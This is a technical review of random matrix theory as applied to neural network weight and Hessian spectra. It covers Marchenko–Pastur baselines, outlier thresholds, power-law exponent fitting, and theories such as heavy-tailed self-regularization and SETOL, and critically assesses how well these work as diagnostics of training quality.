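# Eigenvalue spectra of trained weights and Hessians as diagnostics of neural networks

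## Spectra, random baselines and what a diagnostic has to show

A trained neural network consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Every matrix has a spectrum, a list of numbers that describe how strongly it stretches the vectors it multiplies. At the start of training the weights are random, and the spectra of large random matrices follow well-understood laws. Training changes the weights and so moves the spectrum away from its random starting point. Some researchers hold that the size and form of this departure show how well the network was trained, whether it overfits, and even what it learned. Others study the spectrum of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the network's error as a function of its weights.

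The weight spectrum is attractive as a diagnostic because anyone who has the weights can compute it. Developers release the weights of many models, often without the training data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, note that someone who downloads such a model may have only the weights and a short description, with no record of the model's error on held-out examples and no earlier versions from the training run. The user can test the model on their own questions, but cannot tell which of those questions were in the training data. The question is whether the weights alone are enough to tell if the developer trained the model well.

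### Weights, loss and error

A network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each component, and passes the result to the next layer. W is the layer's weight matrix and b is a vector of offsets. By convention, W has N rows and M columns with N ≥ M, and its aspect ratio is Q = N/M. Analysts transpose any matrix that is wider than it is tall, which doesn't change its singular values. Convolutional layers, common in image models, store their weights in four-dimensional arrays, which analysts must first reshape into a matrix.

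Any such matrix factors as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … of W. Multiplying the i-th column of V by W gives a vector of length νᵢ, so the layer most amplifies the input directions with the largest singular values. The weight spectrum is the set of eigenvalues λᵢ = νᵢ²/N of the M × M matrix X = WᵀW/N. Their average equals the mean square of the entries of W. Many papers call the histogram of these eigenvalues the empirical spectral density (ESD), and some omit the division by N, which rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor.

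Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss, with entries ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, where the w's are all the parameters of the network. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors. At a minimum of the loss, a small step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hε². *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) applies this theory to the Hessian, and a later section describes its spectrum. The Hessian depends on the data as well as the weights, so someone who has only the weights cannot compute it.

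Test error is the error on examples that the network did not see in training. The generalization gap is test error minus the error on the training examples. A network with 2% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 8 percentage points, and so does one with 30% and 38%, but the first network is much better. A metric may therefore track the gap without tracking test error, or track test error without tracking the gap. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018), a founding paper of the field, uses "generalization gap" differently, for the observation that networks generalize better when each training step uses a smaller batch of examples.

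### The spectrum of pure noise

To decide whether a spectrum is unusual one needs to know what an uninteresting one looks like. Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². In 1967 Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the distribution that the eigenvalues of X approach as N and M grow with Q fixed:

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, for λ between λ₋ and λ₊, and zero elsewhere,

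with edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± Q^(−1/2))².

If very large entries are rare enough, the limiting spectrum depends only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries, so the entries need not be Gaussian.

For a layer with N = 4096, M = 1024 and σ² = 1, Q = 4 and the edges are (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. All 1,024 eigenvalues lie between these edges, up to small fluctuations, and are densest near 0.45. The matrix therefore stretches some directions nine times as much as others, measured in squared length, even though the noise has variance 1 everywhere. This happens because random columns are never exactly orthogonal. Any two columns of this matrix have a correlation of about 1/64, which is negligible, but there are more than half a million such pairs, and together they spread the eigenvalues out. As the matrix gets taller, Q grows and both edges approach σ². For a square matrix,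 the edges are 0 and 4σ².

### When a planted direction becomes visible

Learning presumably adds something less random to the noise. The simplest such addition is a rank-one matrix, θσ√N·uvᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of one pattern. Here u and v are unit vectors with N and M components, and θ sets the strength. Adding this matrix to the noise leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged until θ passes a threshold.

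Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this behaviour in a neighbouring problem. They considered random data in which one direction has a larger variance ℓ than all the others, and showed that the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance separates from the rest only if ℓ exceeds a critical value, 1 + Q^(−1/2) in the notation used here. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data; for real data they conjectured the same critical value. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the version that fits weight matrices, where one adds a fixed number of directions to rectangular noise. An outlier appears only if

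θ > Q^(−1/4),

and it then lies at

σ²(1 + θ²)(1/Q + θ²)/θ².

Setting ℓ = 1 + θ² converts either result into the other. For the 4096 × 1024 layer, the threshold for θ is 4^(−1/4) ≈ 0.71. At θ = 1, the outlier is at 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, above the edge at 2.25.

The added matrix can be very small compared with the noise. At θ = 1 its singular value is 64, while the largest singular value of the noise alone is 96. It changes a typical entry of W by about 3% of that entry's standard deviation and accounts for a thousandth of the sum of W's squared entries. Inspecting individual weights would not reveal it, but it shows in the spectrum because all four million small changes form a single pattern.

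Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas also give the overlap between the computed eigenvector and the true direction v. The table continues the example.

| Strength θ | Singular value of the added matrix | Largest eigenvalue of X | Squared overlap with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2.25 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 128 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

When an outlier is close to the edge of the bulk, its eigenvector aligns only roughly with the structure that caused it. At θ = 0.5, the structure exists but does not show up in the largest eigenvalue or its eigenvector, so a layer whose spectrum looks like noise may still contain structure.

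These positions hold in the limit of large matrices. In a finite random matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates about the edge by an amount that shrinks as M^(−2/3), and its rescaled fluctuations follow the Tracy-Widom distribution. With the constants and percentiles in Ma (2012), *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, the largest noise eigenvalue in the example exceeds 2.27 about once in a hundred draws. An eigenvalue at 2.5 is therefore far beyond what chance would produce, while one at 2.28 is a borderline case.

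A single very large weight can also produce an outlier, without any pattern across the weights. A matrix with one non-zero entry also has rank one, and its singular value is the size of that entry. In the example, a weight more than about 45 standard deviations from zero would push an eigenvalue past the edge. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) makes this point about matrices whose entries have been randomly shuffled. Shuffling destroys correlations between entries but keeps their sizes, so a few very large entries are enough to produce an outlier even after shuffling.

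### Trained matrices against the baseline

The textbook picture is easy to reproduce in a small network. Martin and Mahoney trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and compared the eigenvalues of a 512 × 512 layer before and after training. Before training, the eigenvalues ended sharply at about 3.2. Afterwards, the bulk had about the same width, but several eigenvalues lay well beyond it, the largest at about 7.2. They describe such a layer as the sum of a random matrix and a signal. *SETOL* (2025), a later theoretical paper, gives the same account of the simple case, in which a few injected correlations produce a few spikes and leave the shape of the rest of the spectrum unchanged.

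Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested the bulk more closely. In the trained networks they examined, most singular values had the statistics that random matrix theory predicts. They also compared the components of the singular vectors with those of random vectors, and could not reject randomness for most of them. The exceptions were the vectors belonging to the largest singular values. This is better evidence than a histogram that happens to fit, because it tests two separate predictions, but failing to reject randomness does not demonstrate it, as the invisible direction at θ = 0.5 shows.

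The example assumed that σ² was 1, but in a trained layer the variance of the noise is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it from the same spectrum to which the edge is applied. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of doing so, both with an allowance for Tracy–Widom fluctuations. For the first layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits, the two methods placed 51 and 47 of the 1,024 singular values beyond the edge. For the same layer trained on CIFAR-10, where the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted less well, they placed 226 and 260 beyond it. The three small networks in the study were also favourable cases, because earlier tests had rejected heavy-tailed spectra for them, and heavy-tailed spectra have no clear edge.

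With large language models, the estimate of σ² can decide the result. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, applied the Marchenko–Pastur edge to 11 published models. In LLaMA-2-7B they report an average of 1,519 outliers per layer in the query matrices, one of the four kinds of matrix in an attention layer. These matrices are 4096 × 4096, so more than a third of all singular values would count as signal. But Dewage and colleagues take σ² to be the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. For a square matrix this puts the upper edge at twice the median, and about 31% of the squared singular values of a square matrix of pure noise exceed that. A random 4096 × 4096 matrix would therefore show nearly 1,290 "outliers" by the same rule, so the excess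 over noise is real but much smaller than 1,519.

Their experiments on the models' behaviour are more informative. Setting all the supposed outliers in Mistral-7B to zero lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. This drop is less surprising given that the operation removes on average between 75% and 88% of the squared size of three of the four kinds of matrix, and 44% of that of the fourth, the value matrices. Zeroing singular values below the threshold tests the baseline more directly. When they zeroed as many of these in LLaMA-2-7B as there were supposed outliers, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 33%. In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing about a fifth of the singular values, all from below the threshold, lowered the MMLU score from 66% to the level of guessing. A good part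 of the bulk in these models is therefore learned, and Dewage and colleagues accordingly call their threshold a proxy.

### Four claims of rising strength

A proposal to use spectra as a diagnostic may amount to any of these:

1. The spectrum of a trained network differs from that of a random matrix.
2. The difference correlates with the quality of the network.
3. The difference identifies a fault in a single model.
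4. The diagnosis holds up when someone has a reason to alter the spectrum.

The evidence so far supports the claim that the spectra of trained networks differ from random ones, at least in their largest eigenvalues, and disputes about this are mostly over which random baseline to use. But such a difference doesn't show that a network was trained well, because bad training also changes the weights, as when a network memorises its examples.

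Showing that a metric correlates with quality requires a collection of models with known test error and a statistic, which in this field is usually a rank correlation or R². A rank correlation compares only the order of the models by metric with their order by test error, and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's version is the share of model pairs on which the two orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Five models form ten pairs, so a single disagreement gives 0.8. R² also depends on the sizes of the numbers. It is the share of the variation in test error that a fitted line (or another fitted model) accounts for, and for a straight line on one metric it equals the square of the ordinary correlation. The reason for a correlation cannot be determined from either statistic alone. If the larger models in a collection are also the better ones, anything that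 grows with size will correlate with quality, so the choice of collection matters as much as the coefficient.

Even a high correlation can leave a large error in the prediction for a single model. With a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81, and the typical error of the line's prediction is 44% of the spread among the models. Someone who has downloaded a single set of weights needs a cut-off that was fixed before anyone looked at that model and that has known rates of missed faults and false alarms. The effect of false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 overfit badly, and a test catches 45 of them but also flags one sound model in ten. It will flag 140 models, of which 95 are sound.

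All this assumes that developers don't try to manipulate the spectrum. Once a buyer or a regulator attaches consequences to it, the developer has a motive to produce a spectrum that passes. How hard that is depends on how far one can change the weights without changing what the network computes. Some changes of this kind are easy. In a network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, one can double the weights and offsets of one layer and halve the weight matrix of the next without changing any output. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, then become four times as large for the first layer and a quarter as large for the second.

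## How the power-law exponent is measured

Rescaling a layer changes its eigenvalues but not the ratios between them. The exponent α depends only on these ratios, so it stays the same. It is the central metric of heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR), Martin and Mahoney's theory that good training gives weight spectra power-law tails. In such a tail the density of eigenvalues falls as

ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max,

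where λ_min marks the start of the tail and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The share of tail eigenvalues above a level λ falls roughly as λ^(−(α−1)). If α = 3, about a quarter of them exceed 2λ_min, and if α = 2, about half do. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool led by Charles Martin, computes α from the weights alone. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026), a critique of such metrics, describes the usual interpretation, in which most layers of a well-trained model have an α between 2 and 6, a lower value suggests overfitting, and a higher value suggests too little training.

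### From the matrix to α

The standard procedure comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, a general guide to fitting power laws. Applied to a weight matrix, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the singular values of W, and from them the eigenvalues.
2. Take one eigenvalue as a candidate for λ_min and discard everything below it.
3. Fit α to the k eigenvalues that remain, by maximum likelihood.
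4. Measure how badly the fitted curve misses the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the share of tail eigenvalues below any level and the share that the fitted law predicts.
5. Repeat for every candidate, and keep the λ_min with the smallest KS distance, along with its α.

Maximum likelihood picks the α under which the observed eigenvalues would have been most probable. For a power law this has a closed form, the Hill estimator:

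α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), with the sum over the k tail eigenvalues.

Suppose the tail eigenvalues are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and λ_min = 1. Their logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times ln 2, which sum to 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.93, so α = 1 + 4/6.93 ≈ 1.58. The KS distance is 0.33, because the fitted law puts 33% of the tail below 2, where there are no tail eigenvalues.

Setting λ_min too low includes part of the bulk in the fit, and setting it too high discards data from the tail. In a deliberately hard test on artificial data, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate its start well, whereas a 4096 × 1024 layer has only 1,024 eigenvalues in the bulk and tail combined.

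### Other metrics from the same spectrum

The table shows what happens when W doubles, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 as the whole spectrum of a small layer. Logarithms are base 10 unless marked ln, and "norm" means the squared norm, as it often does in this literature.

| Metric | Formula for one layer | Value | After doubling W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ_max | 1.88 | 1.88 |
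| Matrix entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln M, where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Log spectral norm | log λ_max | 1.20 | 1.81 |
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σλᵢ | 1.48 | 2.08 |
| Weighted alpha (one layer's term) | α log λ_max | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| Log α-norm | log Σλᵢ^α | 2.07 | 3.02 |

The first three are shape metrics, and the two norms are scale metrics. Weighted alpha and the log α-norm mix shape with scale, and their values are similar because the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum in the log α-norm. Stable rank is roughly the number of important directions in the matrix. It is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and M if all are equal. Another shape metric, the Marchenko–Pastur soft rank, is the edge of the bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ₊/λ_max. It is about 1 for noise and 3.2/7.2 ≈ 0.44 for Martin and Mahoney's trained layer.

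To get one number for a model, analysts average over layers. Mean α is the plain average of α, and weighted alpha, written α̂, is the average of α log λ_max. A plain average counts a final layer with ten eigenvalues as much as a layer with thousands. Weighted alpha also depends on whether WᵀW is divided by N. Omitting the division adds α log N to each layer's term, which is almost 11 for N = 4096 and α = 3 with base-10 logs. Values of α̂ from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

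Some spectra bend downwards at the top, where a pure power law would continue. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, therefore also fitted a truncated power law,

ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−β) e^(−τλ),

in which the exponential factor takes over at eigenvalues around 1/τ. They obtain two metrics from it, β and τ, and list both as shape metrics. By the definition used here only β is one, since doubling W divides τ by four.

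### Two estimates under one name

Many recent papers skip the search for λ_min, the eigenvalue where the tail starts. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) apply the Hill formula to the upper half of the spectrum, so k = n/2 for n eigenvalues and λ_min is roughly the median. They acknowledge that more principled estimators exist, but found this one more stable and easier to run on hundreds of models. Yang and colleagues used a third rule for their truncated fits, starting the tail at the peak of the spectrum, also because it was faster and more stable.

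All these rules produce α or a similar quantity, but they measure different parts of the spectrum. The search is meant to isolate the tail, while the half-spectrum rule always includes a large part of the bulk, whether or not that part resembles a power law.

WeightWatcher's search and the half-spectrum Hill rule can give very different values of α for random matrices. Mason-Williams and colleagues initialized a 512 × 512 layer 10,000 times and, before any training, found a median α of 9.0 with WeightWatcher. Applying the half-spectrum rule to the Marchenko–Pastur law for the same kind of matrix gives about 2.1. Under the usual range of 2 to 6 for well-trained layers, a layer with α = 9.0 would count as untrained and one with α = 2.1 as well trained. That range applies only to the searched α, so it can't be used to interpret α from the Hill rule.

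Zhang and colleagues write that layers with a larger α tend to be over-trained and those with a smaller α under-trained, the reverse of the usual reading. This is probably a slip, because their own measurements of a model during training show α starting high and falling, which fits the usual reading.

### How large the error is

If the k tail eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law with a known starting point, the standard error of α would be about (α − 1)/√k. For α = 3 and k = 50, this is about 0.28, so a 95% interval would run from about 2.4 to 3.6. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 400 tail eigenvalues. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rough minimum for a reliable exponent.

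However, the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent draws. In a typical random matrix, they repel each other. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) describes this repulsion with a joint density that contains the factor |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for every pair of eigenvalues. Here N is the number of eigenvalues and κ sets the strength of the repulsion. The factor is zero when two eigenvalues are equal, so near-ties are rare and the eigenvalues are more evenly spaced than independent draws would be. With λ_min fixed, this could make the measured α vary less than the formula suggests.

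The search for λ_min has the opposite effect, increasing the error in α, and this effect can be much larger. In the 10,000 untrained layers, α ranged from 3.5 to 57, with a standard deviation of 6.4. At α = 9, the formula gives an error of 1.1 for 50 tail eigenvalues and 2.5 for ten. The spectra were nearly identical, since all the matrices had the same size and came from the same distribution. α probably varied so much because the density of a noise spectrum drops to zero at its upper edge, so the fit becomes steeper as λ_min gets closer to that edge. A small fluctuation that moves λ_min then changes α a great deal. About 17% of these untrained layers had an α between 2 and 6 by chance.

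Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In the 512 × 512 layers, α averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, and the reported standard errors imply a standard deviation across networks of less than 0.4, about what the formula gives for 70 to 90 tail eigenvalues. In the final layer, which has only ten eigenvalues, the standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 8. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for a large layer with a clear tail, but useless for a small layer or one that still looks like noise.

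### Whether the tails are power laws

The fitting procedure returns an α for any list of positive numbers. A straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions also look straight over a limited range. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm is normally distributed) and an exponential. With 100 or fewer observations, their goodness-of-fit test did not, on average, reject the power law for any of the three.

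They recommend comparing candidate distributions directly with a likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits two candidates to the same tail, computes how probable the data are under each, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran this test on two image classifiers (ResNet34 and ViT) and three language models, at a 5% significance threshold. The table gives the number of layers in which one distribution fit significantly better than the other.

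| Model | Layers tested | Log-normal over power law | Truncated over pure power law | Power law over exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 37 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| ViT | 50 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT2 | 49 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT2-Large | 145 | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

(The paper prints 17 for the truncated law in ResNet34, but the percentage beside it implies 14.)

In GPT2-Large, the test favoured neither the power law nor the log-normal in any of the 145 layers. Across all five models, it never favoured the power law over the log-normal. A pure power law can never fit better than a truncated one, because it is the special case τ = 0. Even so, the test rejected the pure law in only 50 of 345 layers. Most results were inconclusive, even against the exponential, which has no heavy tail.

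An inconclusive test may mean that two distributions fit equally well or that there are too few eigenvalues to tell them apart. For the small digit networks, the team pooled each layer's eigenvalues across all 100 networks, which gave 51,200 per layer for all but the final one. The log-normal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential then all fit better than the power law in every layer. This suggests that small samples are a large part of why tests are inconclusive. But pooling can mislead, because a mixture of power laws that start at different points may not be a power law itself. The significance levels also assume independent observations, but eigenvalues are not independent.

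In a true power law, α is the same wherever in the tail the fit begins. In a log-normal or truncated tail, the slope steepens towards the largest eigenvalues, so α depends on λ_min and no single exponent exists. The fitted α can still usefully summarize how quickly the spectrum falls off, provided that everyone computes it the same way. Yang and colleagues advise against using α where the KS distance shows a poor fit, and found the truncated law more robust for models with suboptimal training. Hodgkinson and colleagues, who defend the heavy-tailed view, also derive a truncated power law for weight matrices, and note that it can be indistinguishable from a pure one in practice.

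### How far the shape of the matrix moves α

The Marchenko–Pastur law depends on the aspect ratio Q, so the α of a noise matrix does too. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this in untrained image classifiers with the Hill estimator. Some layers had a much higher α than others, even though none had been trained. Widening the networks made the final layer more elongated and raised its α.

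Under the half-spectrum rule, the Marchenko–Pastur law determines how much the shape of a noise matrix affects α. A square noise matrix has an α of about 2.1, a 4096 × 1024 one about 3.5, and a 512 × 100 one about 3.8. Hu and colleagues trained networks with a 512 × 100 final layer to sort images into 100 categories. In two of these networks, the ordinary method gave the final layer a higher α than well-trained layers typically have, and so classified it as poorly trained. Language models have the same problem because their attention and MLP matrices often differ in shape. Zhang and colleagues observed that the two kinds of matrix start training at different values of α.

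Matrices with the same aspect ratio can still have different values of α if α comes from a search. In the untrained layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues studied, the median α rose from 9.0 for 512 × 512 matrices to 10.6 for 768 × 768 matrices, although both sizes have the same limiting law.

Hu and colleagues propose a correction called FARMS, which cuts each matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed aspect ratio, usually square, and estimates α from the pooled eigenvalues of the blocks. Convolutional layers need a variant that averages several fits. With this correction, the untrained layers all had nearly the same α, whatever their shape, and the α values of the trained networks' final layers were no longer outliers.

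Cutting a matrix into blocks also weakens any pattern that spans the whole matrix. In the earlier 4096 × 1024 example, a planted direction of strength θ = 1 produced an outlier. If that direction is spread evenly over the rows, a 1024 × 1024 block contains a quarter of its squared size. Its singular value within the block is then 32, exactly the threshold for a square matrix of this size, so the outlier disappears. A simpler precaution is to compare α only between matrices of the same shape, such as the same layer in two versions of a model.

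## Theories of why trained weights have heavy tails

Even an exact measurement of the tail exponent α would not explain why training produces heavy tails or why heavier tails should go with lower test error. A theory can fully explain how heavy tails arise and still give no reason to expect α to correlate with test error.

### The phases of heavy-tailed self-regularization

HT-SR began as a way of classifying spectra. Martin and Mahoney sort layers into six phases by the size and complexity of the learned part of the matrix relative to the noise. They call these the "5+1" phases because one of them is a failure. To produce the other five in a single architecture, they trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and changed only the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. The table gives their results over ten runs for the first dense layer, a 4096 × 384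 matrix.

| Phase | Appearance of the spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits all of it | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A shelf of eigenvalues appears just past the edge | 100 |
| Bulk-plus-spikes | A few outliers lie well beyond an intact bulk | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | Outliers move further out, and the edge of the bulk blurs | Between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge separates bulk from tail | 2 |
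| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | None (extreme penalties on weight size cause it) |

Martin and Mahoney also use the phases to compare trained models. They place LeNet5, an early digit classifier, in the bulk-plus-spikes phase and the much larger AlexNet in the heavy-tailed phase, and speculate that all large, well-optimized networks end up heavy-tailed. They assign phases partly by eye. At batch size 16, they describe the same MiniAlexNet layer as a bulk with 9 spikes or with 18, depending on where they draw the edge of the bulk.

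The theory of planted directions applies to spectra up to the bulk-plus-spikes stage. Strongly correlated matrices have no such baseline, so Martin and Mahoney use matrices with independent entries drawn from a Pareto distribution, whose density falls as x^(−1−μ). The largest eigenvalues of such a matrix behave like the squares of its largest entries, which gives α = 1 + μ/2 in the limit of large matrices. This formula gives α between 2 and 3 for μ between 2 and 4, but fits to finite matrices give larger values, and *SETOL* pairs the same range of μ with a fitted α between 2 and 6. The usual range of α for well-trained layers thus matches one calibrated on Pareto matrices, even though the individual weights in trained layers do not follow a Pareto distribution. According to *SETOL*, a Laplace distribution, which has no power-law tail, almost always fits them well. The heavy tail of the spectrum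 must then come mostly from correlations between weights.

In the batch-size experiment, test accuracy fell as batches grew. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let the network pick up fine correlations in the data that large batches average away, and that this self-regularization improves generalization. However, they kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, at 0.01 throughout, and a network with batches of 2 takes 250 times as many steps per pass through the data as one with batches of 500. Above a batch size of about 100, training accuracy fell as well. The random-like layers may therefore have moved less from their initial weights. The experiment shows that changing the batch size alone can move a layer through all five phases, but it doesn't show whether small batches improved test accuracy through better regularization or through more training.

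### SETOL as an argument in steps

In *SETOL*, Martin and Christopher Hinrichs try to derive the metrics of HT-SR from statistical mechanics. They call the theory semi-empirical because the measured spectrum is one of its inputs. It builds on the student–teacher model, in which a student vector learns from examples labelled by a teacher vector. The expected error on new examples is one minus the average overlap between the two vectors. The argument for matrices runs as follows:

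1. Write the accuracy of the network as a product of layer qualities. This assumes that layers contribute independently, which Martin and Hinrichs call a mathematical convenience.
2. Treat the trained layer W as the teacher, and consider all student matrices S whose spectra have the same limiting form. Define the squared layer quality as the average squared size of the overlap matrix SᵀW/N. The definition and the choice of students are both assumptions.
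3. Simplify the average with two approximations. The annealed approximation takes the logarithm after averaging over the data instead of before. The high-temperature approximation gives only a weak preference to students that agree with the teacher. Martin and Hinrichs assume both.
4. Keep only the directions that belong to the largest eigenvalues, on the assumption that these carry what generalizes.
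5. Change variables from the students' weights to their correlation matrices. The derivation produces an extra term, the logarithm of the product of the retained eigenvalues. Martin and Hinrichs assume that this term is zero, so that Σ ln λᵢ = 0. This is the trace-log condition.
6. Evaluate the remaining integral for a very wide layer. Given the earlier assumptions, they derive a squared quality of Σ G(λᵢ), where G(λ) is the integral of a function R(z) from the start of the retained range up to λ. R(z) is the R-transform, a function that encodes the shape of a spectrum.
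7. Choose a formula for R(z) and fit its parameters, such as α or the largest eigenvalue, to the measured spectrum. With a suitable choice and further approximations, weighted alpha follows.

None of these steps gives α = 2. Martin and Hinrichs state that SETOL doesn't require α = 2 for the best quality, and that the value comes from HT-SR observations of published models. They conjecture that an ideal layer meets three conditions at once: α is about 2, the trace-log condition holds for the tail, and the directions that generalize lie in the tail.

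Suppose a layer has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which average 1. The trace-log condition selects the largest five because their product is 1. Rescaling the layer would change this product, so one has to fix the scale first.

The trace-log condition does not imply α = 2 either. In a power-law tail that starts at λ_min, the average of ln λ is ln λ_min + 1/(α − 1). With the mean eigenvalue set to 1, this average is zero for α = 2 if λ_min is 0.37, and for α = 3 if λ_min is 0.61. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the trace-log condition and α = 2 coincide in real networks.

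A more basic difficulty is that the teacher is the trained layer itself. The formula measures how well students overlap with that layer, whether the layer learned something true or memorized its training examples. SETOL excludes memorization by assuming that the layer is "typical", meaning that it fits unseen data as well as it fits the training data. Generalization is therefore partly an assumption of the theory. The formula also depends only on eigenvalues, so replacing a layer's singular vectors with random ones would ruin the network without changing the layer's calculated quality. At best, the formula can rank layers in which training has already associated large eigenvalues with useful directions.

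### Tests on small digit networks

Martin and Hinrichs tested these ideas on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. They report that the network approached the trace-log condition and α = 2 together, and that accuracy began to fall beyond that point. The assumption that the tail carries what generalizes also held best when α was at or slightly above 2. These results support the conjecture in one small architecture.

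They also pushed α below 2, prompted by the language model Llama-65B, in which many layers had an α above 6 and a few had one below 2. They suspected that some layers were compensating for others that had failed to learn. To imitate this, they reduced the number of trainable parameters in the digit network, so that one layer had to learn more of the task. That layer's α fell below 2 and the network performed worse. They also saw signs of hysteresis, in which a layer's state depends on its earlier training as well as its current settings. Very small batches or very high learning rates also lowered α and accuracy, and could create correlation traps, which are outliers that remain after the weights are shuffled.

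Below α = 2, then, heavier tails went with worse networks, the reverse of what HT-SR predicts above 2. Interpreting a fall in α during training therefore requires knowing whether the layer's α is above or below 2. This can be hard to tell when α is close to 2, because the fitting error is typically a few tenths.

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) examined 30 more MNIST networks, with five random starts at each of six learning rates. It compared the number of eigenvalues that the trace-log condition selects with the number in the fitted power-law tail. The trace-log condition selected more eigenvalues in all 57 hidden layers with α of at least 2, and fewer in the three with α below 2. At the highest learning rate, the first hidden layer had an average α of 2.00, and the two counts differed by at most 13 in tails of roughly 160 eigenvalues.

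This is close agreement, but in other models the difference can reach 50. The agreement also depends on how the eigenvalues are scaled. With the mean eigenvalue set to 1, the average logarithm of the tail eigenvalues in those five first layers was −0.005, close to the zero the condition requires. Dividing the squared singular values by the layer width instead gave an average of −4.2. Martin offers a partial argument for the scale but does not explain why the trace-log condition and the power-law fit agree on it.

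### The renormalization argument

Martin also gives a reason why α = 2 might be special. He borrows from renormalization, a method in physics that removes fine detail step by step and looks for what stays the same. Applied to a spectrum, it groups the eigenvalues into bands of equal ratio, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. The sum of the eigenvalues in a band that starts at Λ is proportional to

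Λ^(2−α).

At α = 3, each band contributes half as much as the one below it. At α = 2, all bands contribute equally, and at α = 1.5, each contributes about 1.4 times as much as the one below it. Martin calls the sum of these contributions the spectral energy and interprets it as the leading part of the layer's quality.

Below α = 2, a few of the largest eigenvalues can dominate the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sum may then be non-self-averaging, meaning that it differs greatly between networks trained on different samples of the same data, however large the layers are. Martin proposes that a layer with α below 2 has fitted peculiarities of its training sample, and that the best learning happens at α = 2. The mean of a power law diverges at α = 2, as Martin calculates, while the variance is already infinite at α = 3. Martin's argument replaces an earlier one in *SETOL*, which wrongly stated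 that the variance becomes infinite below α = 2.

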